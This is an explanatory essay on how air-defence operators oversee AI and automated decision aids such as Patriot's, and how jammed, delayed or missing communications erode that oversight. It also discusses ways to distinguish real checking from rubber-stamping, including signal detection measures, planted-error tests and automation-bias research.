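# Human judgment over AI decision aids when communications are degraded

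## What does the operator do, and what do failing communications take away?

Air defence means finding aircraft and missiles, establishing whose they are, and shooting down the hostile ones before they do damage. Computers have done a growing share of this work since the late 1950s. In many modern systems, software called a *decision aid* interprets the sensor data and recommends an action, which a person, the *operator*, can approve, refuse or stop. Older aids follow rules that engineers wrote, while newer ones, in air defence and in military command more widely, use models trained on data.

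The operator is supposed to catch the aid's mistakes. To do this, he or she must be able to recognise a wrong recommendation and stop it in time, which is called *substantive oversight*. *Rubber-stamping* is approval that the operator would have given whether or not the recommendation was right. Both end with the same button press, so telling them apart requires deliberate testing. Both also depend on radars, radios and links between posts, which an enemy has good reason to attack.

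### One aircraft, from radar to launch

The US Army's Patriot missile system is a convenient example because the Army has published a good deal about how it works. A Patriot battery has one radar, a set of launchers, and a control station in a shelter on the back of a truck. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes the three-person crew inside the station. A tactical control officer and an assistant work directly with the automated system, and a third soldier runs the communications.

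The radar detects an aircraft flying into its sector. At this point the crew knows only that there is an object of possible interest. The radar continues to scan, and software joins the successive positions into a *track*, the running record of one object's position, speed, height and supposed identity.

A neighbouring battery, a ship or a radar plane may also be watching the same aircraft. These units share what they see over *datalinks*, radio networks that automatically pass tracks and positions between them. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an older Army manual, a battery exchanges data only over Patriot's own internal link. Its battalion headquarters handles the outside networks, including Link 16, a jam-resistant link that aircraft, ships and ground units all use. In that arrangement, tracks from the outside networks reach the battery through the battalion.

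Software then has to merge the reports by determining whether the ship's track and the one on the battery's radar are the same aircraft or two aircraft close together. If the software gets this wrong, the screen may show an aircraft that does not exist or give one aircraft another's identity. The Army is moving towards more merging. Its new command system, IBCS, combines data from several sensors into a single firing solution, according to a 2025 report in The Watch, a military journal.

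The battery then tries to identify the aircraft by sending an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A valid answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since it may be civilian, its transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code, or noise may have covered the reply. The US services knew early that the exchange was fragile, and the Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) set out shared procedures meant to strengthen Mode 4, the encrypted military form of IFF then in use. Crews and software therefore also consider other evidence, such as the aircraft's speed, its height and whether it is keeping to an agreed air route. The track is then labeled unknown, friendly or hostile.

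If the label is hostile, the software estimates the aircraft's target and arrival time, then matches it with a launcher to produce the recommendation. The U.S. Army's air-defence field manual, FM 3-01 (2020), calls this step threat evaluation and weapons assignment.

The crew then decides, though often not alone. The authority to fire belongs to a chain of commanders, who may keep it or delegate it. Under the older manual, a Patriot battalion and the brigade above it normally keep three dedicated circuits open for the air battle: one for automatic data, one for officers to discuss identification, and one for their assistants to pass engagement orders. For short-range units, the U.S. Army delegates firing decisions to the lowest level the rules allow, because a rocket or a small drone leaves no time to ask a higher commander.

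When the crew approves, the control station sends a launch command to the chosen launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio. After launch, the radar picks up the missile and opens a two-way link with it, and the computer steers the missile to the target. The crew then assesses whether to fire again.

### Who does what along the way

The crew does very little of this manually and instead supervises a computer that runs the process. Engineers call this *supervisory control*. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's interest in space flight, where a radio signal may take minutes or hours to arrive. Because nobody on the ground can steer a distant spacecraft from moment to moment, Sheridan proposed that people on the ground set the goals and the machine on board handle the details. Supervisory control thus began as an answer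 to poor communications, but air defence adopted it mainly for speed.

The operator still has real work to do, but does it indirectly, through a display generated by the same computer they supervise. In Sheridan's list, the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when something looks wrong, and learns from the result. For air defence, Drzymala and colleagues add that the operator must interpret the system's data correctly and adapt to new conditions.

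Dividing the work into stages shows how much the computer has done before the operator is asked anything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A Patriot crew can set some of these separately, choosing automatic or manual identification and automatic or semi-automatic engagement. With automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, the work divides roughly as follows.

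| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The radar searches, IFF queries go out, datalinks bring in other units' tracks | Computer |
| Analysing it | Positions become tracks, reports merge, each track gets a label | Computer |
| Choosing an action | Threats get a priority, a launcher is matched to the target, someone says yes or no | Computer proposes, operator decides |
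| Carrying it out | The launch command goes out and the missile flies to the target | Computer, once the operator has approved |

The operator makes the final decision, but that does not by itself put the whole system under human control. If the analysis has labeled a friendly aircraft "hostile", the recommendation to fire follows logically from the label, and an operator who checks only whether the recommendation fits the screen will find that it does. To catch the error, the operator has to check the evidence behind the recommendation, and needs a way to get that evidence without relying on the faulty analysis.

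Parasuraman and colleagues were wary of automating everything that can be automated. According to Hawley and colleagues, Parasuraman's group argued that designers should allow for the operator's need to take an active part, even if this reduces performance somewhat, and should consider how reliable the automation is and what happens if it fails.

The four stages show where the software works, but they are less useful as a theory of how crews behave. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex real systems. So the table can show where an error could enter, but not whether a given crew would notice it.

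### Waiting for a yes, or waiting for a no

Sheridan also drew up a ten-step scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator altogether. Steps five and six matter a great deal here. At step five, *approval by consent*, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At step six, *approval by exception*, the computer gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion and carries it out if the operator does not veto it.

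The two can produce the same result every time if the link is good and the operator is alert, but their results may differ if the operator's message never arrives.

Under consent, the weapon does not fire if the operator's approval fails to reach it. A friendly aircraft is safe, but a hostile one gets through even though the operator tried to stop it. Under exception, the missile launches when the time runs out if no veto has reached the weapon. This stops a hostile aircraft, but it also shoots down a friendly one, even if the operator correctly recognised it and sent the veto in time.

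Messages can also fail to reach the operator. If a recommendation never appears on the screen, a system that works by consent waits, but one that works by exception keeps counting down even though the operator doesn't know there is anything to refuse. The log may later look the same as if the operator had seen the recommendation and let it stand.

These results follow from the definitions, and a real weapon may have further safeguards. A designer could, for instance, make the countdown stop whenever the link drops. The weapon would then operate by consent instead of by exception, and a hostile aircraft could get through, as it can whenever consent is required and the link is down.

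Which link has failed also matters. In a Patriot battery the operator sits close to the equipment, so the failed link may well be the one to headquarters. The crew is then in the same position as the weapon in the examples above. The crew either needs approval from headquarters before it fires or may fire unless headquarters forbids it, and in both cases it has to decide what silence on the radio means.

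### What jamming, delay and missing sensors remove

*Degraded communications* are links or sensor feeds that are jammed, delayed, intermittent or partly missing. Military writers often use a longer phrase for these conditions, such as the Royal Australian Air Force's "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited" communications. Three kinds of trouble are worth distinguishing because each deprives the operator of something different.

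*Jamming* drowns a radio link or a sensor in noise. When it hits a link, the operator stops receiving tracks from others and can no longer hear from them that an aircraft is friendly or that the crew must hold fire. The U.S. Army distinguishes positive control of the airspace, in which an agency tracks and identifies aircraft electronically, from procedural control, which relies on orders agreed beforehand. A post without links is left mostly with procedural control, whose rules may be good but were written before anyone had seen the aircraft in question.

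Armies plan for communications failures. The 2020 manual recommends a ranked list of primary, alternate, contingency and emergency channels, and warns that a backup must not rely on the primary. In the older description, Patriot battalions kept a high-frequency radio as a backup for both voice circuits. But voice is a poor substitute for a datalink, because someone can read out the position of one doubtful aircraft but not the positions of every aircraft in the area several times a minute.

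*Latency* is the delay between an event and its appearance on the operator's display, or between a command and its effect. It takes away time and a current picture. If the display is ten seconds behind, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, about the speed of an airliner, is 2.5 kilometres from where the operator sees it, unless the software corrects for the delay by showing a predicted position. Delay can also disrupt the merging of reports, since an old position from a ship and a fresh one from the battery's radar may look like two aircraft. Outgoing commands can be delayed too, and a veto that arrives after the launch command does not prevent the launch.

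*Partial sensor loss* is the failure or restriction of some sources while others keep working. It takes away independent evidence. Suppose a battery loses its datalink from a radar plane while its own radar runs normally. The track stays on the screen with the same symbol and label, but the crew can no longer compare two views of the aircraft from different equipment. It can only compare the label with the data the software used to derive it. That may expose an error in the software's reasoning, but if the radar data are wrong, everything on the screen will still be consistent.

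The number of items on a display is a poor guide to how much evidence there is. Patriot's radar set handles detection, tracking, identification and missile guidance, so a target's height, speed and identity can look like separate facts and still depend on one piece of equipment. Drzymala and colleagues list conflicting identification information among the known problems of the job. A conflict is unpleasant for a crew with seconds to decide, but it is also a warning. If one of the two sources is lost, the conflict disappears from the screen and the operator is less well informed.

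In practice the three kinds overlap. Jamming a radar causes partial sensor loss. Jamming a datalink cuts the post off from other units and their sensors, while a partly jammed link may deliver messages late. Zhang and Yu (2026), in *Development Trend of U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations*, compared the 2020 and 2025 editions of the field manual and found much more emphasis on distributed, networked operations in the later one. Spreading units out and connecting them gives operators more sources while the network is working, so they lose more when it fails.

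### False signals and silent failures

Jamming takes information away, while *spoofing* feeds a link or sensor false signals. A jammed radar shows noise, a blank sector or a track that keeps breaking up, which usually gives the operator some reason for doubt. A spoofed radar may show a clear aircraft that isn't there, and if the false signal is good, the operator has no such reason. However, light jamming can shorten a radar's range without anyone noticing, and a clumsy spoof can be detectable.

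Oversight depends more on whether the operator knows that something has failed. The U.S. Army instructs its units to deal with network outages at once and to follow set procedures until the network is back, but someone has to notice the outage first. An operator who knows that the datalink is down can treat the remaining tracks with more suspicion, call the battalion by voice, or hold fire a little longer if the threat allows it. A partial sensor loss is *silent* when nobody tells the operator about it. The operator then trusts poorer evidence as much as before, and there is less to counteract automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of weighing other evidence.

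*The problem of automation*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, attributes such trouble to poor feedback rather than to automation itself. In its account, the equipment works well in normal conditions, but people get into difficulty when conditions exceed its limits and they have had too little feedback from it. Patriot soldiers seem to have a similar worry. When Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 operators, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by the harm they could do to a mission, an incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, averaging 6.9 out of 8. Conflicting identification averaged 3.8. The sample is small and these are opinions, but the top-ranked problem includes not knowing the system's limits, and a silent failure changes those limits without notice.

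When a datalink freezes, the operator may see little sign of it. The last tracks it delivered can stay on the display for a while, moving smoothly along their old headings because the software projects them forward. New aircraft do not appear. An empty patch of screen may mean that the sky there is empty or that nobody is reporting on it any more, and the operator cannot tell which unless the display marks the difference.

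## How can substantive oversight be told from rubber-stamping?

If all of a decision aid's recommendations over a year are right, an operator who checks each track before approving them will leave the same record as one who approves them without looking. The records match because there was no recommendation that either operator should have refused.

Substantive oversight differs from rubber-stamping in how the operator would have responded to a wrong recommendation. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow a test for this from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. One of their examples is an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves. It would have labelled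 a husky in the snow as a wolf. The operator with the perfect year may be in the same position. If the word "fire" on the screen prompted the approvals, they were correct only because the aid's recommendations were correct.

An observer can find out more by examining whether the operator's circumstances would have let anyone catch an error, or by planting an error and watching what the operator does. The examination is easier and should come first, since finding that no one could have caught an error can settle the question.

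### What an operator needs in order to catch an error

Substantive oversight seems to require evidence that does not come only from the aid, enough time, the skill to read the evidence, and real power to refuse. The need for each is easiest to see when it is missing and the other three are present. Suppose the aid has labeled a friendly aircraft hostile and recommends firing at it.

If an aircraft is wrongly labelled hostile and the operator has no independent evidence, everything on the screen is consistent with that label, just as it would be if the aircraft really were hostile. Neither expertise nor extra time would help the operator catch the error.

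Whether a source counts as independent depends on the error. If the radar itself is at fault, the operator needs a source that uses different equipment, such as a voice call to a neighbouring battery. Annett and Giordano (2026) raise the same concern about AI-supported command in *Losing the Loop*, two articles from the US National Defense University. They write that the decision loop "becomes self-referential" if commanders check the aid's outputs only against other outputs and never against outside facts.

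An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, poses a dilemma: if the reviewer redoes the aid's work, there is little point in having the aid, and if not, there is little point in having the reviewer. This doesn't hold for many air-defence decisions, because checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. An operator doesn't have to recompute a track to refute the label "hostile", since one valid IFF reply may be enough, or one call from the airfield the aircraft has just left. The dilemma is more serious when no single fact would settle the question, as with a long target list that software has compiled from more intelligence data than a person could read. The reviewer can then do a sanity check and catch absurdities, according to the article, but can't verify the reasoning.

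The operator needs enough time to notice the recommendation, get the evidence, decide, and get any refusal to the weapon before launch. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, quote a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an advocacy group, asking for "sufficient time for deliberation". A fixed number of seconds would not work as a standard. Ten seconds is plenty for seeing whether an aircraft is inside an agreed air corridor, but too short if the only independent source is a headquarters that takes a minute to answer. The available time has to be compared with the time the particular check takes, which a failing link can lengthen even when the aircraft is no faster than before.

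The Cipher Brief article gives a good example of overseers lacking skill, from a program that the news organisation ProPublica reported on in 2025. Microsoft employed engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems, and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes for them. The escorts could see every change, but they were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand what they were entering. Similarly, an independent radar feed doesn't help an air-defence operator who doesn't know what a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder looks like on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training overseers, the obvious remedy, as inconsistent across studies, and says the same of showing them the system's confidence scores.

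The remaining condition is that the operator has the power to stop a launch. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it. A veto may get lost on the way to the launcher, or a superior may fire despite it, which reduces the veto to advice. Evaluators can easily check the technical half of this condition by sending a refusal in an exercise and seeing whether the launch sequence stops. The organisational half is harder to check, because a unit in which nobody has ever refused may have had no occasion to, or may have taught its operators that they would be punished for refusing.

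Skill is the only condition for substantive oversight that a failing communications link doesn't directly affect, but the operator may have practised only with complete information.

The four conditions are probably not enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an earlier account that requires causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is close to the power to refuse, and epistemic access covers much of the evidence and the skill to read it. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the state of the person. An operator with good evidence, ample time, long experience and full authority may still be exhausted, or may not care. Gaube and colleagues likewise find that intervention depends partly on the overseer's willingness to act. An inspector cannot easily observe willingness, so the four conditions establish only that an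 operator *could* catch an error.

If the operator with the perfect year had only one screen, fed entirely by the aid, and eight seconds per recommendation, then they were rubber-stamping, however good the results and however conscientious they were. Even if all four conditions held, they may still have been rubber-stamping.

### Meaningful human control

People have debated a closely related question since 2013 under the name *meaningful human control*. According to Horowitz and Scharre, the phrase first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 that criticised the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons. The government had promised that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 asked what this promise ruled out, since even a fully autonomous weapon has a human who sets some of its parameters. Article 36 (2015)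 later argued that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

The main accounts since then overlap with the four conditions, but none matches them.

| Account | Evidence | Time | Skill | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Adequate information on the target area, on why an object is a suggested target, and on the weapon's effects | Not a listed requirement, but each attack needs "timely consideration" | Not listed | A person must take a positive action to start the attack |
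| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful | No minimum; seconds can be enough | Proper training | Design and testing that ensure effective control; no need to recall a weapon in flight |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The system must respond to the relevant facts and to human moral reasons | Implied in the capacity to respond | People must be able to appreciate what the system can really do | Some person in the chain, who need not be the operator |
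| Annett and Giordano | The ability to question outputs and understand how they arose | Friction that forces a pause; set points for human review | Technical fluency and "cognitive discipline" | The ability to challenge or override, at the moment of decision or earlier through design |

Article 36, an organisation, asks for information on why the aid has suggested a target. This is useful, but an explanation generated by the aid isn't independent evidence, and a wrong label can come with a fluent explanation. Article 36 also requires that those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the outcome, which isn't among the four conditions. Accountability may well make people more careful, but it doesn't enable them to catch errors, and without those conditions it mainly ensures that someone can be blamed.

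Horowitz and Scharre want a definition of meaningful control that fits how armed forces already fight. They accept that a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control. But they reject the International Committee's demand for "full contextual and situational awareness", because commanders have lacked this since at least the catapult. They also reject its demand for a way to abort every attack, because even a thrown rock can't be recalled. Neither objection applies to the four conditions, which require some independent evidence and a chance to refuse before launch.

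Their example of a fighter pilot is a harder case. The pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, with seconds to decide and all information about the engagement coming from sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre regard this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the sensor data with what they know about the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation. That seems right as far as it goes, and it is a reason to require independence from *the aid* rather than from machines in general. A pilot who knows that a friendly flight is due to return along that bearing has a fact that the targeting computer may lack, but one who has only a fused symbol to go on is closer to the person with the light bulb than Horowitz and Scharre allow. Their standard is also whether the decision is lawful, and an operator could act lawfully on the information available without having had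 any chance of noticing that the aircraft was friendly.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the whole system, including its designers. Their *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant facts and with the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. Their *tracing* condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. On this account, an operator could rubber-stamp for a year while the weapon remained under meaningful human control, provided that the engineers and commanders had built it and set its limits well enough. Some readers will see this as an objection to the theory, but it can also be a reminder that substantive oversight by the operator is one safeguard among several, and that a safe year doesn't show which safeguards worked.

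They also say operators have a duty, rarely mentioned in the military literature, to check in advance whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, much as a pilot inspects an aircraft before takeoff. Designers should make this check possible. Operators could use the four conditions as a checklist at the start of a shift and again whenever a link fails.

Annett and Giordano (2026) come closest to addressing this question, because they define involvement by whether a person can "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override" the system's outputs. They sort systems into five levels, from software that organises data to weapons that adapt and direct themselves, and describe how human judgment moves from the moment of action into design and policy as autonomy rises. Their earlier article, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, also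 calls for a fault in the system to produce a signal early enough for a person to respond "before consequence". The weak point in their 2026 definition is the phrase "or through upstream design authority", which allows a decision made months before the engagement to count as involvement. Whether approval in advance should count is disputed. Their remedies include checkpoints and auditable logs. Logs are useful, but they can show every checkpoint as completed even when the operator read none of them.

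### Why the approval rate proves nothing

The approval rate in such a log does not reliably show whether operators are checking the recommendations. A commander cannot safely infer rubber-stamping from a record of approving everything, or checking from a record of refusing one recommendation in twenty.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations to fire, 50 are wrong. One reviewer has stopped reading them and refuses 50 at random to look diligent. Another checks each one and refuses 40 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10 right ones. These numbers are illustrative, as are any in the rest of this section that don't come from a named study.

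| | Random reviewer | Checking reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations stopped, out of 50 | about 2.5 | 40 |
| Right recommendations refused, out of 950 | about 47.5 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 5% | 80% |
| d′ | 0 | about 3.15 |

The random reviewer lets 47 or 48 wrong shots go ahead and the checking reviewer lets 10 go ahead, with identical approval rates.

To tell the two apart, compare the *catch rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that the operator refuses, with how often the operator refuses right ones. The catch rate is not enough on its own, because an operator who refuses everything scores 100% and, in air defence, lets every hostile aircraft through. Psychologists have used *signal detection theory* to make this kind of comparison for decades, and Gaube and colleagues recommend thinking about the monitoring of AI systems in the same terms.

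The theory works like this. Each recommendation leaves the operator with some impression of how fishy it is. Right recommendations vary in fishiness and form a bell curve, and wrong ones form another bell curve further along the scale. The operator refuses anything that looks fishier than some cut-off, which is called the *criterion*. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Its formula is

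d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations refused) − z(share of right recommendations refused)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. For the checking reviewer the shares are 80% and about 1.05%, which gives 0.84 − (−2.31), or about 3.15. For the random reviewer both shares are 5%, so d′ is 0.

Rubber-stamping produces a d′ of 0, meaning that the operator's answer is unrelated to whether the recommendation is right. But no operator can do better than 0 if the aid is the only source of evidence and the screen looks the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

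The criterion can change without changing d′. If the two bell curves have the same width, as this simple version of the theory assumes, the checking reviewer could move the cut-off to catch 95% of the wrong recommendations, but would then refuse about 63 right ones. Or they could catch only half of the wrong ones and refuse about one right one. Which is better depends on how bad it is to miss a missile compared with shooting down a friendly aircraft, and that is for commanders to decide. If an operator's d′ is near 0, no criterion will let them reliably tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

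These calculations require knowing which recommendations were wrong. In real operations this is often unknown, because an aircraft that an operator declined to shoot at may fly away unidentified. Errors are also too rare to accumulate quickly. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 times, a unit would need about 20,000 recommendations to collect 20 errors.

### A test with planted errors

Alternatively, testers can introduce errors deliberately. They alter a recorded or simulated air picture so that the aid makes some wrong recommendations, scattered among right ones. The operator approves or refuses each recommendation as usual, with the launchers disconnected, and the testers record each answer and when it came. A refusal that would have reached the weapon too late counts as an approval.

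The same operators also take the test with a jammed datalink, a delayed display or a missing sensor. The second run needs different errors of about the same difficulty, and half of the operators should start with the degraded condition, so that practice doesn't hide or exaggerate the effect of the degradation.

Suppose there are 20 planted errors in each run, and an operator catches 18 with good links and 6 with degraded ones. With only 20 errors per run, the true catch rates are uncertain. The 95% intervals, by the standard exact method, are roughly 68% to 99% for good links and 12% to 54% for degraded ones. They don't overlap, and if the links made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by luck about once in 4,000 tests. A drop from 18 to 15 would be much harder to detect, because a gap that large would occur by luck about two times in five. A unit that wants to detect moderate harm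 therefore needs more errors or more operators. Pooling operators complicates the analysis, because several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

The result also depends on how the operator handles correct recommendations. If each run also includes 180 of these and the operator refuses 4 of them each time, d′ falls from about 3.3 to 1.5, so the operator can still tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but much less well. An operator who reacts to the jamming by refusing half of all recommendations, whether right or wrong, has a d′ of 0, even though they catch 10 of the 20 planted errors instead of 6.

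Testers can use the four conditions to find the cause of a poor score. They can repeat the degraded run with the clock paused, a voice line to another radar post, or an experienced instructor in the seat. If the catch rate recovers when the clock stops, the operator lacked time. If it recovers only with the voice line, the operator lacked evidence.

### Can operators recognise the planted errors?

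Airports have run a version of this test for years. *Threat image projection* occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. Screeners can sometimes tell that the inserted image is fake. In interviews for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, they described some images with visible artefacts and others that were implausible because the weapon was too easy to find for a terrorist to have put it there. Screeners then rated a sample of 600 images for both faults. In *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) noted that artificial-looking images could undermine the method, and tested this concern on security officers in a simulated screening task.

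The problem is probably worse in air defence. An airport can plant a fake gun during normal work because a false alarm leads only to a bag search. Nobody wants to plant a fake hostile aircraft on the screen of a battery that may have to fire, so the test has to take place during an exercise, and the crew will know it is an exercise.

But this objection weakens a good score more than a bad one, because recognisable plants and the knowledge of being watched should both make errors easier to catch. There is little reason to expect a crew that catches 6 of 20 planted errors under those conditions to do better in combat, and a crew that catches 18 may well do worse. Testers can make the plants harder to recognise by corrupting the sensor data so that the aid produces the mistake itself, instead of drawing a fake symbol on the display, and by replaying errors the aid has really made. Afterwards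 they can ask the operators which recommendations were planted. Operators who can't tell better than chance were not relying on signs that an error was planted.

### Do people miss errors because they are rare?

The other objection is better supported. People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when the rare things are no harder to see. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment, by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and transport security officers.

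A test in which half of the recommendations are wrong would therefore overstate the operator's ability to catch errors. Even the 20 errors among 200 recommendations in the example above may be far more than a good aid would make.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. In signal detection terms, their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The shift may be overestimated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. But if the pattern carries over to AI decision aids, an operator who has seen only good recommendations for months can still tell a bad one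 from a good one, but has become very reluctant to call it bad.

The shift was larger in studies that told people after every answer whether they had been right, presumably because a long run of "correct, nothing there" teaches them how rare targets are. The operator with the perfect year is in this situation if someone confirms each approval. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people broadened it to include more items, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. Judging one recommendation at a time seems at least as similar to sorting as to searching a cluttered image, and air-defence crews often never learn what a track really was. So it isn't certain whether rarity makes them more or less likely to reject a recommendation. The safest course is to give the test the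 same error rate and the same feedback as the job. At 2 errors per 100 recommendations, 20 planted errors require 1,000 recommendations, which a unit would have to spread over many training sessions.

Planting errors also changes the performance that the test measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the experimenters added extra displays with a known T and gave feedback on those alone, the students found more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback. This complicates testing, because a crew that knows errors are being planted may be more alert than one that has never had any planted. It also gives commanders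 a reason to plant errors permanently, since the measured catch rate then reflects how the operators actually work. Planting errors may not be the best use of effort in every job. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

Becker and colleagues also found that the choice of plants matters. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os. An eye-tracking follow-up, where most plants were of one letter, suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often, rather than inspecting more of the display. Finding letters on a screen is very different from assessing a hostile track, but the same problem could arise. A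 unit that plants only friendly aircraft with broken transponders may train its crews to look for broken transponders, and even an excellent catch rate will not show how they would handle a spoofed track or a position that is thirty seconds old.

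## Why do operators approve without checking?

An operator with the evidence, time, skill and power to stop a wrong recommendation may still approve it. Psychologists have studied why since the 1990s, largely with simulated flying tasks, and there seems to be more than one cause. Some people see the aid's answer and stop looking for anything else. Others are busy with a different task, have watched an uneventful screen for too long, or have lost the ability to do the aid's job themselves. The remedies differ by cause. A second person may help a busy operator but won't help one who has forgotten how to identify an aircraft.

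### Following the aid against better evidence

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the errors that automation bias produces into omission and commission. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, as when an air-defence crew overlooks a missile that the software never flagged. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction, as when the crew fires at a friendly aircraft that the software labelled hostile.

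In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 of these map and gauge events in all.

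Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
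| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students caught about 35% of the aid's wrong instructions. Only one student caught all six, and nearly a quarter caught none. The evidence against the aid was on the same screen, the students had practised reading it, and they were free to ignore the instruction. The joystick task kept them busy, but the students without the aid were just as busy and missed almost nothing. This is good evidence that people can miss an error even when they have everything they need to catch it.

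Excessive trust doesn't explain the errors very well, because the students followed the aid even though they underrated it. On average they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Their errors were more closely related to their feelings about responsibility. Students who agreed after flying that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" had followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), though some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. The experiment also doesn't show whether they failed to look at the gauges or looked and still believed the aid. The difference matters to designers because a more prominent gauge mainly helps people who didn't look.

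In the trade press, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall. It gained them about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly and lost them about 6 on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it was wrong about one time in five. The scoring was more lenient on the planted errors, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher, and people might rely less on an aid that failed that often. Still, the benefit of an aid depends on its error rate, which can rise unnoticed when a sensor or datalink fails.

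In another experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 48 pairs work together, with the second member of each pair helping to monitor while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid didn't help either. Students who had heard about automation bias in advance did better, following 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they still caught only 57% of the wrong instructions, and they made no fewer omission errors.

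Skitka studied students at a desktop simulator, not missile crews, but mentions that a companion study found the same bias in professional pilots working in two-person crews. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, examined the problem in military command. She was concerned that people who accept a computer's solution as correct tend not to search for contradictory information, and that time pressure can make this worse.

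### Busy, bored or out of practice

*Complacency* is poor monitoring of automation that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had often studied separately. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Complacency affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

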